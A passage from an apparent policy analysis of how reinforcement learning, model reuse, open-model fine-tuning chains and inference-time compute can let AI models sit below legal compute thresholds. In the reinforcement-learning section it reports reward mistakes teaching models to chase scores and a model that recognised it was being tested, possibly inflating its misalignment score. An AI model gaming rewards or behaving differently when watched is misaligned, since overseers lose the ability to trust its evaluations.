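The capability index is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The two versions give similar results. o1 scores 142.7 on Epoch AI's public index and 142.5 on Anthropic's, while o3 scores 147.1 and 149. 机器之心 reports these figures, and IT之家, another Chinese outlet, gives them with some rounding.

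| Model | Developer | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |

The comparison makes sense only within each company. OpenAI measured loss on its own code and Anthropic used different text, so the 0.279 figure is not evidence that Claude predicts better than GPT-4o. Anthropic also scored Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in public configurations.

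Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 points above its Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same loss, and OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points above its GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the public index has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so the gap between o1 and GPT-4o equals about a year of progress. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 but predicted text better, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3.

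In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The earliest figures are somewhat uncertain because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the average loss per token.

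None of these figures measures a model's training compute. Developers can lower loss at the same compute by using better data or algorithms, so two models with equal loss can have used very different amounts. Kaplan argues, according to 机器之心, that algorithms have improved so fast that training compute is a much worse guide to ability than loss is. The table therefore can't show that o3 used less compute than GPT-4.5. If o1's reinforcement learning took 8% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute and o3's took ten times that, o3's total would be about 1.8 times GPT-4o's pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 was a larger model than GPT-4o, but OpenAI has not published how much more compute it took.

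The figures are also stronger evidence against a limit on loss than against a compute threshold. Any amount of reinforcement learning leaves loss unchanged, but it adds to the compute total under laws that count post-training. Reinforcement learning weakens a compute threshold only to the extent that it improves a model more per operation than pre-training does. Measuring that would require compute figures that both companies keep private.

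Reinforcement learning may not account for all of the rise in scores either. Epoch AI points out that developers began using heavier reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and more compute to run their models within the same few months. On Epoch's measure from WeirdML, a programming benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools, progress did not speed up when reasoning models arrived. This may be because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such tasks, in which case its gains would be narrower than the index suggests.

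Pre-training became important again in 2026. OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen about seven times faster since early that year than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the testing organisation METR. METR also found that scores on the capability index did not speed up as much, according to 机器之心. The same fall in loss therefore corresponds to different gains in ability at different times. Pachocki attributes the faster fall mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only in small part to AI doing the research.

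A developer that replaces pre-training with reinforcement learning may also get a model that behaves worse. Kaplan warns that a limit on pre-training would push developers to apply very heavy reinforcement learning to small base models, and a compute threshold could have the same effect if reinforcement learning adds more capability per operation. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a mistake in one environment's rewards can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, scores improved as the base model got larger: Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because the comparison varies base model size, not the amount of reinforcement learning. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested,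 which may have improved its score.

### Kickstarting and reincarnation

A developer can use an earlier model to shorten a new model's reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a new model (the student) starts from scratch but trains partly to imitate one or more existing models (its teachers). The student is meant to overtake its teachers, unlike in ordinary distillation. Simon Schmitt and co-authors tested this in 2018 on agents, programs that learn to act in simulated environments. With several specialist teachers, an agent matched one trained without teachers in 9.58 times fewer steps and ended up performing 42% better. The 9.58 figure counts steps rather than operations, and each step takes more operations if the teachers have to run alongside the student.

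Reincarnation speeds up a new agent's reinforcement learning by reusing an earlier agent. The new agent might start from the old one's parameters, imitate its behaviour or learn from its stored experience. Rishabh Agarwal and co-authors reported in 2022 that this cut the compute needed to match the earlier agent by a factor of 10 to 15, and the compute needed to surpass it by a factor of 2 to 5. The smaller range is more relevant to a developer trying to get a better model under a threshold, though it comes from game-playing agents much simpler than a modern language model.

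Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI proposed a way to measure the benefit of reusing a model. He defines "adjusted compute" as the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance from scratch, and divides it by the compute actually used to get the value of the reuse. If budgets grow fourfold a year, last year's model was trained with only a quarter as much compute as this year's. Even if all of that compute carried over, a new run of 10^26 operations would perform like a run of 1.25 × 10^26 from scratch, so the value of the reuse would be 1.25.

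A legal threshold changes that calculation, because a developer staying below it does not increase the compute it uses per run. Suppose it trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then uses that model to kickstart another run of the same size. If all the benefit of the first run carried over, the new model would perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10^26 operations. A third run could reach 2.7 × 10^26 in the same way, with none of the three models over the American threshold. These figures are upper limits, because in practice much of the benefit would be lost each time. Reuse is still more useful to a developer whose compute is fixed than to one whose compute is growing.

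### Growing a trained model

In model expansion, a developer copies a trained model's parameters into part of a larger model, adds new ones and continues training. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos collected experiments in which expansion saved between 20% and 76% of the compute for a larger model. In one, the researchers used 1% of the total compute on the small model, and the expanded model matched one trained from scratch while using about half as much compute.

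The top of that range comes from DeiT-B, an image-recognition model. The same method saved 39% on BERT-Base and 60% on GPT-Base, which are language models. Another method, which started from models half the size of the target, saved 45% on BERT-Base but only 22.5% on the larger GPT2-Medium. GPT2-Medium has about 345 million parameters and Llama 3.1 405B has more than a thousand times as many, so savings at the scale of a 10^26 training run are uncertain.

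If the saving is 50%, a model that would normally need 1.5 × 10^26 operations takes 7.5 × 10^25, including those used to train the smaller model. It stays below the American threshold even if every operation counts, because the training is more efficient. Whether the law counts both stages matters when each is below the threshold but their sum is above it, for example when a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and grows it with another 6 × 10^25, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. The state laws would probably add the two, because they include "other material modifications" to an earlier model.

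| Method | Reported saving | Earlier model's compute under the state laws | Under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarting | About 10 times fewer steps to match a model trained from scratch | Probably not counted, because the new model has its own parameters | Probably not counted, except for any data the earlier model generates |
| Reincarnation | 10–15 times to match the earlier agent; 2–5 times to surpass it | Counted if the new run continues from the old parameters; otherwise probably not | Probably the same, plus data generation |
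| Expansion | 20–76% | Probably counted | Probably counted |

A company that does not want its earlier training compute to count toward a threshold has a reason to train a new model from scratch, even when continuing from the existing parameters would be cheaper.

### When another company modifies an open model

The count is harder to apply when a different company continues the training. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and releases the weights publicly. An unconnected company downloads the model and adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The addition is 22% of the original compute, slightly more than the share that raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 10% to 71%, so the modified model could be considerably better at reasoning than the original.

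In California, the modified model probably fits the definition of a frontier model. But neither company used or planned to use more than 10^26 operations itself, so on the more natural reading of SB 53, nobody has duties for it. If the original developer had planned to do the same 2 × 10^25-operation upgrade itself, the law would have covered that developer from the start of training.

A company that modifies a model may have different duties if it is already a frontier developer because of another model. The duty to publish a transparency report does not clearly depend on how much of the model's compute the company supplied. A large AI company could therefore owe a report for the modified model when a start-up that did the same work would not.

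In the EU, the original model is far above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so its developer has systemic-risk duties, even if it releases the weights openly. The modifier used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below its cutoff of 3 × 10^25 under the one-third rule, so it is not a provider. But if it cannot find out the original model's compute, for example because nobody has published it, the fallback cutoff of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP applies. The modifier used about six times that much, so the same work would make it a provider.

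| Who does the extra 2 × 10^25 of training | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer | Covered | Covered |
| An unconnected company that knows the original compute | Probably neither company covered | Original developer covered; modifier not |
| An unconnected company that cannot find out the original compute | Probably neither company covered | Both covered |
| An unconnected company that is already a frontier developer | Modifier probably owes a transparency report | Depends on whether it knows the original compute |

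The vetoed SB 1047 would not have covered the modifier either, because its fine-tuning rule applied only to models that were already covered.

If three more unconnected companies extended the chain, each adding 2 × 10^25 operations to the previous version, the last model would have a total of 1.7 × 10^26. On the same reading of California's law, there would still be no frontier developer. Each company would have to publish its weights or license them to the next, so the arrangement suits developers of open models much better than companies trying to keep a commercial lead.

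## Experiments on spending compute when a model is used

Instead of using more compute in training, a developer can use more each time the finished model answers a question. The laws don't count this compute, so a model below the threshold stays below it however much compute it uses to answer. How much this helps a developer depends on how much training compute it can replace and how much each answer then costs.

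### Ways to use more compute on one question

The simplest way to use more compute when a model is run is to let it write more reasoning before it answers. Ten times as much reasoning takes about ten times as much compute. Models that have had reinforcement learning on reasoning make better use of the extra length, because they can detect a mistake and try another approach.

A developer can also run the same question many times and choose an answer by majority vote or with a checker, such as a program that tests each answer or a second model that scores it. If a model gets a problem right in 5% of its attempts, 60 attempts will include at least one right answer about 95% of the time, and a reliable checker will find it. A vote probably won't, because some wrong answer is likely to be more common. If the model succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, it needs about 30,000 attempts for the same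 chance.

In search, the model proposes several next steps, a checker scores each one, and the model continues only from the best. Developers can also have several copies of a model work together, for example by having one copy divide up a task, others do the parts and another review the results. The scaffolds in the earlier distillation experiment worked roughly like this.

### Early estimates of the exchange rate

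In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated the exchange rate between training and inference, which is how much extra compute per answer makes up for a given cut in training compute. They made the estimate for Epoch AI, using published results on language models, programs that solve coding problems, and agents that play the board game Hex.

| Kind of task | Cut in training compute | Extra inference compute |
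|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or narrow skills | About 10 times | 10–100 times |
| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or divide into easier parts | About 100 times | 100–1,000 times |
| Tasks where checking an answer is cheap and failed attempts cost little | 1,000–10,000 times | 100,000–1,000,000 times |

The trade in the last row depends on whether every attempt can be checked. Extra attempts at a coding problem kept helping when a program could test them all. When the model could submit only ten answers, it had to guess which were best, and 28 times the inference compute reduced the training compute needed by at most a factor of about 10. Villalobos and Atkinson saw the larger trade only in coding and formal mathematical proofs. They had low confidence in it because they extended their curve over twice the range of the data, and because the gains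 from more attempts ran out on an easier mathematics test.

They also found that combining techniques usually saves less than the separate savings suggest, because many techniques work in the same way. A later Epoch AI analysis, *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns*, likewise reports that the trade is often useful over a range of a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns outside it.

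*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether compute spent when a model is used can substitute for training compute. The researchers gave a Google model, PaLM 2-S*, 500 competition mathematics problems. They first trained versions of the model to revise wrong answers and to score each step of a solution, because prompting alone did not make it good at either task. About 38% of correct answers became wrong at the next revision, so the researchers used a vote or a checker to choose among the successive answers.

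They sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty and chose the best method for each level. Easy problems gained most from repeated revision, while hard ones needed a mix of revision and fresh attempts. This approach performed as well as the usual method of picking the best of many attempts, and used as little as a quarter of the compute. In one case it needed 64 attempts instead of 256.

The researchers then compared the small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each question once. The larger model costs 14 times as much to train and to run, and they let the small model spend the whole difference on inference. How far that goes depends on R, the number of tokens the model generates over its life divided by the number it was pre-trained on:

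inference multiplier = 14 + 39/R

At an R of 0.16, the small model can use about 258 times its normal compute on each question. At an R of 22, closer to that of a popular product, it can use about 16 times. With extra inference, the small model did better than the larger one on easy and medium questions, especially when R was low. The larger model usually did better on hard questions or under heavy use, and extra inference barely helped on the hardest questions.

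The setup favoured the small model. The researchers left out the compute used to judge how hard each question was, which took 2,048 attempts per question, and they gave the larger model no extra training data to match its size.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Reasoning models made the trade much easier to study, because developers now sell the same model at several reasoning settings. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared longer reasoning with majority voting among several attempts, using a fixed 32-billion-parameter model. Longer reasoning used fewer tokens to reach the same accuracy on mathematics problems, but voting could be 1.6 times faster because the attempts ran in parallel.

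*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) is the closest recent test of the exchange rate between training compute and compute spent when a model is used. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international agreement built on compute thresholds. He matched public benchmark runs with estimates of each model's training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens over the whole test, and models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. That is about 14 times as many tokens for a tenfold cut in training compute, although the post gives the ratio as 10^1.4, or 25.

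The ratio in operations is lower, because a smaller model uses fewer operations per token. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that the compute for one token is close to the square root of the training compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute would then use about a third as much per token, so 14 times the tokens would take only about 4.5 times the operations. The rule is rough, though, and OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, differ ninefold in training compute but only 1.4-fold in active parameters. If that ratio were typical, the smaller model would need about ten times the operations, the low end of the 2023 estimate.

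Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off as token use increased in models from every period, but at higher token counts in newer models. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. The larger gpt-oss model gained about five times as much from extra reasoning as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller gained more on tau2-bench, an easier test. His data do not cover repeated attempts with a checker, the method for which the 2023 estimates were most favourable.

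Long tasks complicate the exchange rate between training compute and compute spent when a model is used. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's score and cost at six reasoning settings, with two versions of the harness (the software that feeds the game to the model and keeps its notes).

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's earlier reasoning |
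|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard harness, the maximum reasoning setting scored highest and cost about half as much as no reasoning, probably because a model that plans better needs fewer moves and every move costs money. The better harness raised the score more than any reasoning setting did, and it also cut the cost. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports a similar result for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored about three times as high with fewer output tokens. Developers can make such changes after release.

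On other tests, extra reasoning adds little. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, and its figures imply that the model scored only about 1.7 points lower at the medium reasoning setting. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that a model's score typically levels off as its thinking time rises.

### When the trade is affordable

Suppose a developer wants the capability of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations. At the $1.80 per chip-hour used earlier, training Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $1.50 per 10^18 operations, so this run would cost about $750 million. If the model has a trillion active parameters and a typical answer takes 5,000 tokens, each query takes 10^16 operations (2 per parameter per token) and costs about 1.5 cents at the same rate.

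The developer could instead train a model with a tenth or a hundredth of the compute and compensate by using more compute on each query. The table uses the 2023 exchange rates between training and inference compute for ordinary language tasks and for reasoning tasks. The last column gives the number of queries at which the extra inference compute equals the compute saved on training.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Training cost | Inference per query | Cost per query | Saving used up after |
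|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | $750 million | 1× | $0.015 | – |
| 5 × 10^25 | $75 million | 10× | $0.15 | 5 billion queries |
| 5 × 10^25 | $75 million | 100× | $1.50 | 455 million queries |
| 5 × 10^24 | $7.5 million | 100× | $1.50 | 500 million queries |
| 5 × 10^24 | $7.5 million | 1,000× | $15 | 50 million queries |

A service with 300 million users who each ask one question a day would use up the saving in the second row in 17 days and the saving in the last row in four hours. The trade makes no sense for such a service. For a specialist product with a million queries a day, the saving could last almost 14 years in the second row and 50 days in the last. Few customers would pay $15 for help with an email, but an engineering firm might well pay it for a difficult design problem. Companies can also make the saving last longer by offering heavy reasoning only to customers who pay for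 it.

Avoiding the law has very little effect on these results. If compliance costs $2 million, as in the earlier example, avoiding it would pay for about 13 million more queries in the second row, on top of 5 billion. A developer that prefers the smaller model probably does so to save $675 million on training.

A developer with a popular product has a reason to do the opposite and train a small model for much longer than would be optimal, because the model will be cheap to run. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that using about 16 times the training compute can cut inference compute by a factor of five. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models have been shrinking by about 40% a year relative to the size that scaling laws would recommend for their training compute. Commercial pressure therefore pushes widely used models towards a compute threshold.

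### Ord's argument

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has given the fullest account of what the shift to inference means for governance. He published it in February 2025 as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* and later revised it. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference when customers use a model from inference while training the next one, because the two have different effects.

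If developers put most new compute into running models for customers, new models will arrive more slowly. The chips that trained a frontier model can run a very large number of copies of it (Dario Amodei of Anthropic has estimated millions). If each copy needs 100 times more compute to perform well, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers, which would give governments some time to study them. Stolen weights would also be worth less, because the thief would still have to pay for inference.

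On the thresholds, Ord cites evidence that ten times more inference is worth 3 to 10 times more pre-training. He gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that performs like a 10^27 model when it uses 10,000 times more inference. Over four tenfold increases, his range gives a factor of 81 to 10,000, so the model could perform like one trained with anywhere from about 8 × 10^25 operations, which is under the American threshold, to 10^28. Ord accepts that performance often levels off before inference is scaled this far, but notes that developers keep finding ways to delay this, and that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini.

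He doesn't conclude that governments should abandon thresholds. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, so he expects the most capable systems to still be above the thresholds.

The second use of inference is to produce training data. A developer lets a model reason at length, trains a new model to give equally good answers without the long reasoning, and repeats the process with the new model. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself, using a search that consulted its neural network thousands of times per move. It then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen. After 40 days, the program had a rating of 5,185 with search, compared with 3,739 for the earlier AlphaGo version that beat the world champion Lee Sedol. Without search, the final network still had a rating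 of 3,055, about the level of a professional player.

When Ord wrote, nobody had shown that the same loop works for language models, and he lists many reasons why it might stall. If it did work, the compute from rounds like AlphaGo Zero's would add up under the state laws because they all train one network, but a developer that trained a fresh model each round could probably restart the count. The AI Act counts compute used to generate training data, but Ord points out that its duties begin only when a company places a model on the EU market, so the public might not learn how far an internal model had advanced.

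Ruiloba Portilla considers this second use the more serious threat to thresholds. His evidence is indirect. Models are getting smaller for their training compute, and the cost of reaching a given score on one broad index of benchmarks has been falling about 73-fold a year, so generating good training data is getting much cheaper. Both trends would also occur if companies only wanted cheap products.

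### Could 10^24 operations match 10^26?

In *Beyond Training*, a September 2026 paper classifying ways to govern inference, Ansari makes the stronger claim that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. He gives no data or source for the figure, but it comes after a summary of a paper by Pistillo and Villalobos that contains a matching rate. They write that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute "usually" reduces training compute by a factor of about 100.

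That rate matches the middle row of the 2023 table, and Villalobos co-wrote both papers. In 2023, however, he and Atkinson limited it to tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or can be divided into easier parts. The later summary omits that condition, and Ansari applies the saving to capability in general.

The newer evidence supports part of the claim. Ruiloba Portilla's comparison covers a tenfold difference in training compute. If the same ratio held for a second tenfold step, a 10^24 FLOP model would need about 200 times as many tokens as a 10^26 FLOP model. But he compared the models at a score of 70%, below the 77% that o1 reached in 2024. His result shows that smaller models can reach a middling score by using more tokens, but not that they can match the best score of a much larger model. If a smaller model's performance levels off before that point, using more tokens will not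 get it there. Snell and colleagues found the same limit on their hardest questions.

A hundredfold saving in training compute is plausible for problems where a program can check the answer and the smaller model sometimes succeeds. There is almost no evidence of such a saving for open-ended work or for tasks that depend on knowledge the smaller model never learned. Better algorithms can also let a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP match an old one trained with 10^26, but that effect is separate from using more compute at inference.

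### One user with a large budget

One reply to these concerns is that a capability that depends on heavy inference is expensive to use widely. Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to offer the public cheap versions of their models and to keep the versions that use more inference for internal work or a few customers. At $15 a query, a small model that performs like a large one would be too expensive to use for flooding the internet with scams or replacing a large workforce.

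Serious harm may not need wide use, though. Ord gives the example of someone seeking information about chemical or biological weapons, who needs a model to perform well on only a few tasks. In the worked example, 100,000 queries at $15 each cost $1.5 million, far less than the $750 million needed to train the larger model. That is far too much for most criminals but small for a government or a wealthy group. The price is also likely to fall. Ruiloba Portilla cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls by a median of 50 times a year, which would cut $15 to 30 cents in a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while computing capacity as a whole grew 2.6-fold.

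Heavy inference is a more convincing route to dangerous cyber capabilities than to the biological ones Ord mentions, because hacking attempts are easier to check. Villalobos and Atkinson name hacking as one of the few important tasks where checking is easy, because an attacker can run an exploit against a copy of the target and see whether it works. A small model could try thousands of times. Checking a recipe for a biological weapon takes laboratory work, so a user with 1,000 answers from the model may have no way to tell which is right.

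A well-funded attacker would still do better with a larger model and the same inference budget. A smaller model is attractive mainly if it is easier to get, for example because its developer published the weights, or if it has weaker safeguards because no law required its developer to assess the risk.

### Proposals to regulate inference

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that the United States and the EU count inference compute towards their thresholds, using the exchange rates above. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations and run with 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference would then count as about 5 × 10^26. It is hard to decide whose inference to count. If a regulator counts only what the developer offers, a customer can exceed that amount with a short program that asks the same question 1,000 times. If it counts what any user could do, almost every model's total rises a hundredfold,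 which in effect lowers the American threshold to 10^24.

Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations of pre-training, for models that are also trained to use heavy inference. He acknowledges that this would make the rules more complicated and the line less clear. Reasoning training is now so common that the lower threshold would probably become the main one.

His other suggestion is to test what models can do with a large inference budget. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference compute into account. The Commission could also use such tests to designate models below 10^25, which California has no power to do. These tests may miss what a model can do for an attacker who uses more inference compute than the tester did.

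*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) proposes that regulators monitor inference compute along with data and new algorithms. Caputo expects the end of easy gains from pre-training to bring many more companies close to the frontier, which would make it harder for regulators to rely on watching a few well-known developers.

Ansari looks for controls on the use of models instead of their training. He lists 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and judges that the basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use. The ratings are mostly his own, though a second person rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. Cloud companies could, for example, apply "know your customer" checks to heavy users of inference as well as to companies that train large models. But a training run involves one large customer for weeks or months,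 while inference arrives as a huge number of small, often automated requests, and inspecting them would intrude on users' privacy.

Ansari rates none of the 20 mechanisms as adequate against a state that runs models itself. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can also remove the controls built into it, leaving only the controls on the platform that runs it. A well-funded user with an open model and its own chips would avoid those too.

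## What developers have trained since the lines were drawn

### How many models are above each line

By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The earliest was GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023. Developers announced about two more each month during 2024, and at that pace the total would have passed 60 in the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI placed far fewer models above 10^26. Its highest estimate in 2025 was about 5 × 10^26, for xAI's Grok 4.

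Some of the models in these counts are probably misclassified. Suppose Epoch AI's central estimate for a model is 2 × 10^25, twice the EU threshold. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure is below the threshold is about 15% when the 90% band is a factor of 3 either way, 31% when it is a factor of 10, and 37% when it is a factor of 31. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the total is more reliable than the classification of any one model. The counts also omit models that companies trained but never announced.

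When a developer discloses very little, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. This is reasonable for a rough count, but it doesn't help identify developers who are avoiding a threshold, because it would overestimate the compute of a strong model trained with unusually little.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published enough detail about V3 to calculate its training compute. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Meta used more than 11 times as much compute to train Llama 3.1 405B, yet V3 beat it on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

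DeepSeek's V3 is below the EU line once its compute is corrected for utilisation, as the Commission's guidelines require. Without that correction, the result would depend on which peak speed is used. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100. At the 16-bit peak, those hours amount to 9.9 × 10^24 operations, just under the line. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, though, for which the chip's peak is twice as high, and at that peak the total would be 2 × 10^25. With the correction, adding reinforcement learning on the scale of R1-Zero's, about a fifth of pre-training, would bring the total only to about 4 × 10^24.

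DeepSeek probably did not limit V3's training compute to avoid the EU's 10^25 threshold. It released the model in December 2024, eight months before the EU's duties on model providers began, and could have used three times as much compute while staying just under the threshold. Efficiency better explains the result, particularly V3's design, which activates only 37 billion parameters at a time. American limits on chip exports did influence the training, because they left DeepSeek using H800s.

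### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. OpenAI had found that more reinforcement learning on a smaller base model improved results faster than more pre-training did. Applying the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken longer, and competitors were releasing new models every few months.

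OpenAI has not published the training compute of either GPT-5 or GPT-4.5, so the comparison between them is uncertain. If GPT-5's base model was about the size of GPT-4o and its reinforcement learning used ten times as much compute as the earlier illustration assumed for o3, the total would be roughly nine times GPT-4o's pre-training compute, which might exceed GPT-4.5's total. Epoch AI thought such a large increase in reinforcement learning compute was unlikely in the time available.

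OpenAI probably did not choose GPT-5's size to stay under 10^26. No American law in force used that number when OpenAI trained the model, and Newsom did not sign SB 53 until seven weeks after GPT-5 came out. The EU's threshold was in force, but it is ten times lower, and a modest cut from GPT-4.5's size would not have brought the model under it. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to prefer a smaller model, since GPT-4.5 was expensive to run and the company withdrew it from its developer service within months.

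GPT-5 also makes it unclear how to count training compute. OpenAI describes it as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that decides which one answers. A regulator would have to decide whether these are separate models with separate compute totals or parts of one model. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a single foundation model and does not mention systems that combine several.

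### Anthropic's statement about Claude

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", had used less than 10^26 operations, and that many had used considerably less. His first statement left open whether these totals included reinforcement learning, but he then confirmed that they did, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026).

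The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic named no models. The company also favours a lower legal threshold of 10^25, and its case is stronger if people believe the current American threshold misses leading models. SB 53's ban on materially false statements concerns catastrophic risk, so it would not obviously apply to a misleading compute figure. Still, many employees know the real totals, and an outright falsehood would be risky for a company asking for stricter rules.

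Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of model sizes on LessWrong, replied in the same thread that the statement is consistent with larger totals for Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. He thinks the models below 10^26 include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0. He had previously estimated about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series, and he revised his assumptions because of the statement.

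| Assumption about the Opus 4 series | Before the statement | After |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Computing used, in H100 chips | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Pre-training compute by the formula (FLOP) | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

Nesov based his earlier estimate on chip supply, prices and likely profit margins, and it was above the American threshold. Halving the number of chips and assuming a format that runs at half the speed cuts that estimate to a quarter. The new figure is still a guess, and he adjusted it to fit what Anthropic said, so it can't independently confirm Anthropic's statement.

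Outside estimates for Mythos are much higher. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's jump in ability, quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic trained it with about 10^27 operations, based on the company's total computing supply. The analysis adds that this roughly matches the long-run trend in training compute. A calculation in *my picture of the present in ai*, also on LessWrong, starts from 300 megawatts of computing, or about 200,000 H100s. At their 8-bit peak these chips perform 4 × 10^20 operations per second, so three months at 40% utilisation gives 1.3 × 10^27. With 16-bit numbers the total would be about 6 × 10^26. Both totals are well above 10^26, but they depend on the guess that Anthropic gave one run that many chips for that long.

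If Mythos did pass the 10^26 threshold, Anthropic gained little by keeping other models under it, because most of SB 53's duties already applied to the company. Anthropic has a stronger reason to make the Opus models cheap to run, since customers use them heavily. A company exploiting the gap below 10^26 would also be unlikely to draw attention to it.

Better methods probably account for much of the change. Nesov estimates that pre-training improvements during 2026 roughly tripled effective compute. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, a model of the same ability would now take about 10^26. He expects a model matching Fable 5.2 to need more. The 2026 models would then be near or below the unchanged line because developers get more ability from each operation.

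Unclear counting of compute may also be a factor. Nesov suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI continue pre-training the same base model between releases, and that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos. Under SB 53, the continued pre-training would count, but the compute used to train Mythos probably would not. McCandlish did not specify in the statement where Anthropic starts the count for a model built from an earlier one, or whether it includes generating training data. If Anthropic counts only the compute spent since the previous release, a model could be below 10^26 by the company's count but above it under the statute.

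### What developers have said about legal lines

No developer seems to have said publicly that a compute threshold in an AI law changed the size of a training run. This is weak evidence that the thresholds had no effect, because a company that had made a run smaller to avoid a safety law would gain nothing by announcing it. Internal documents or an employee's account would be much better evidence, but neither has become public.

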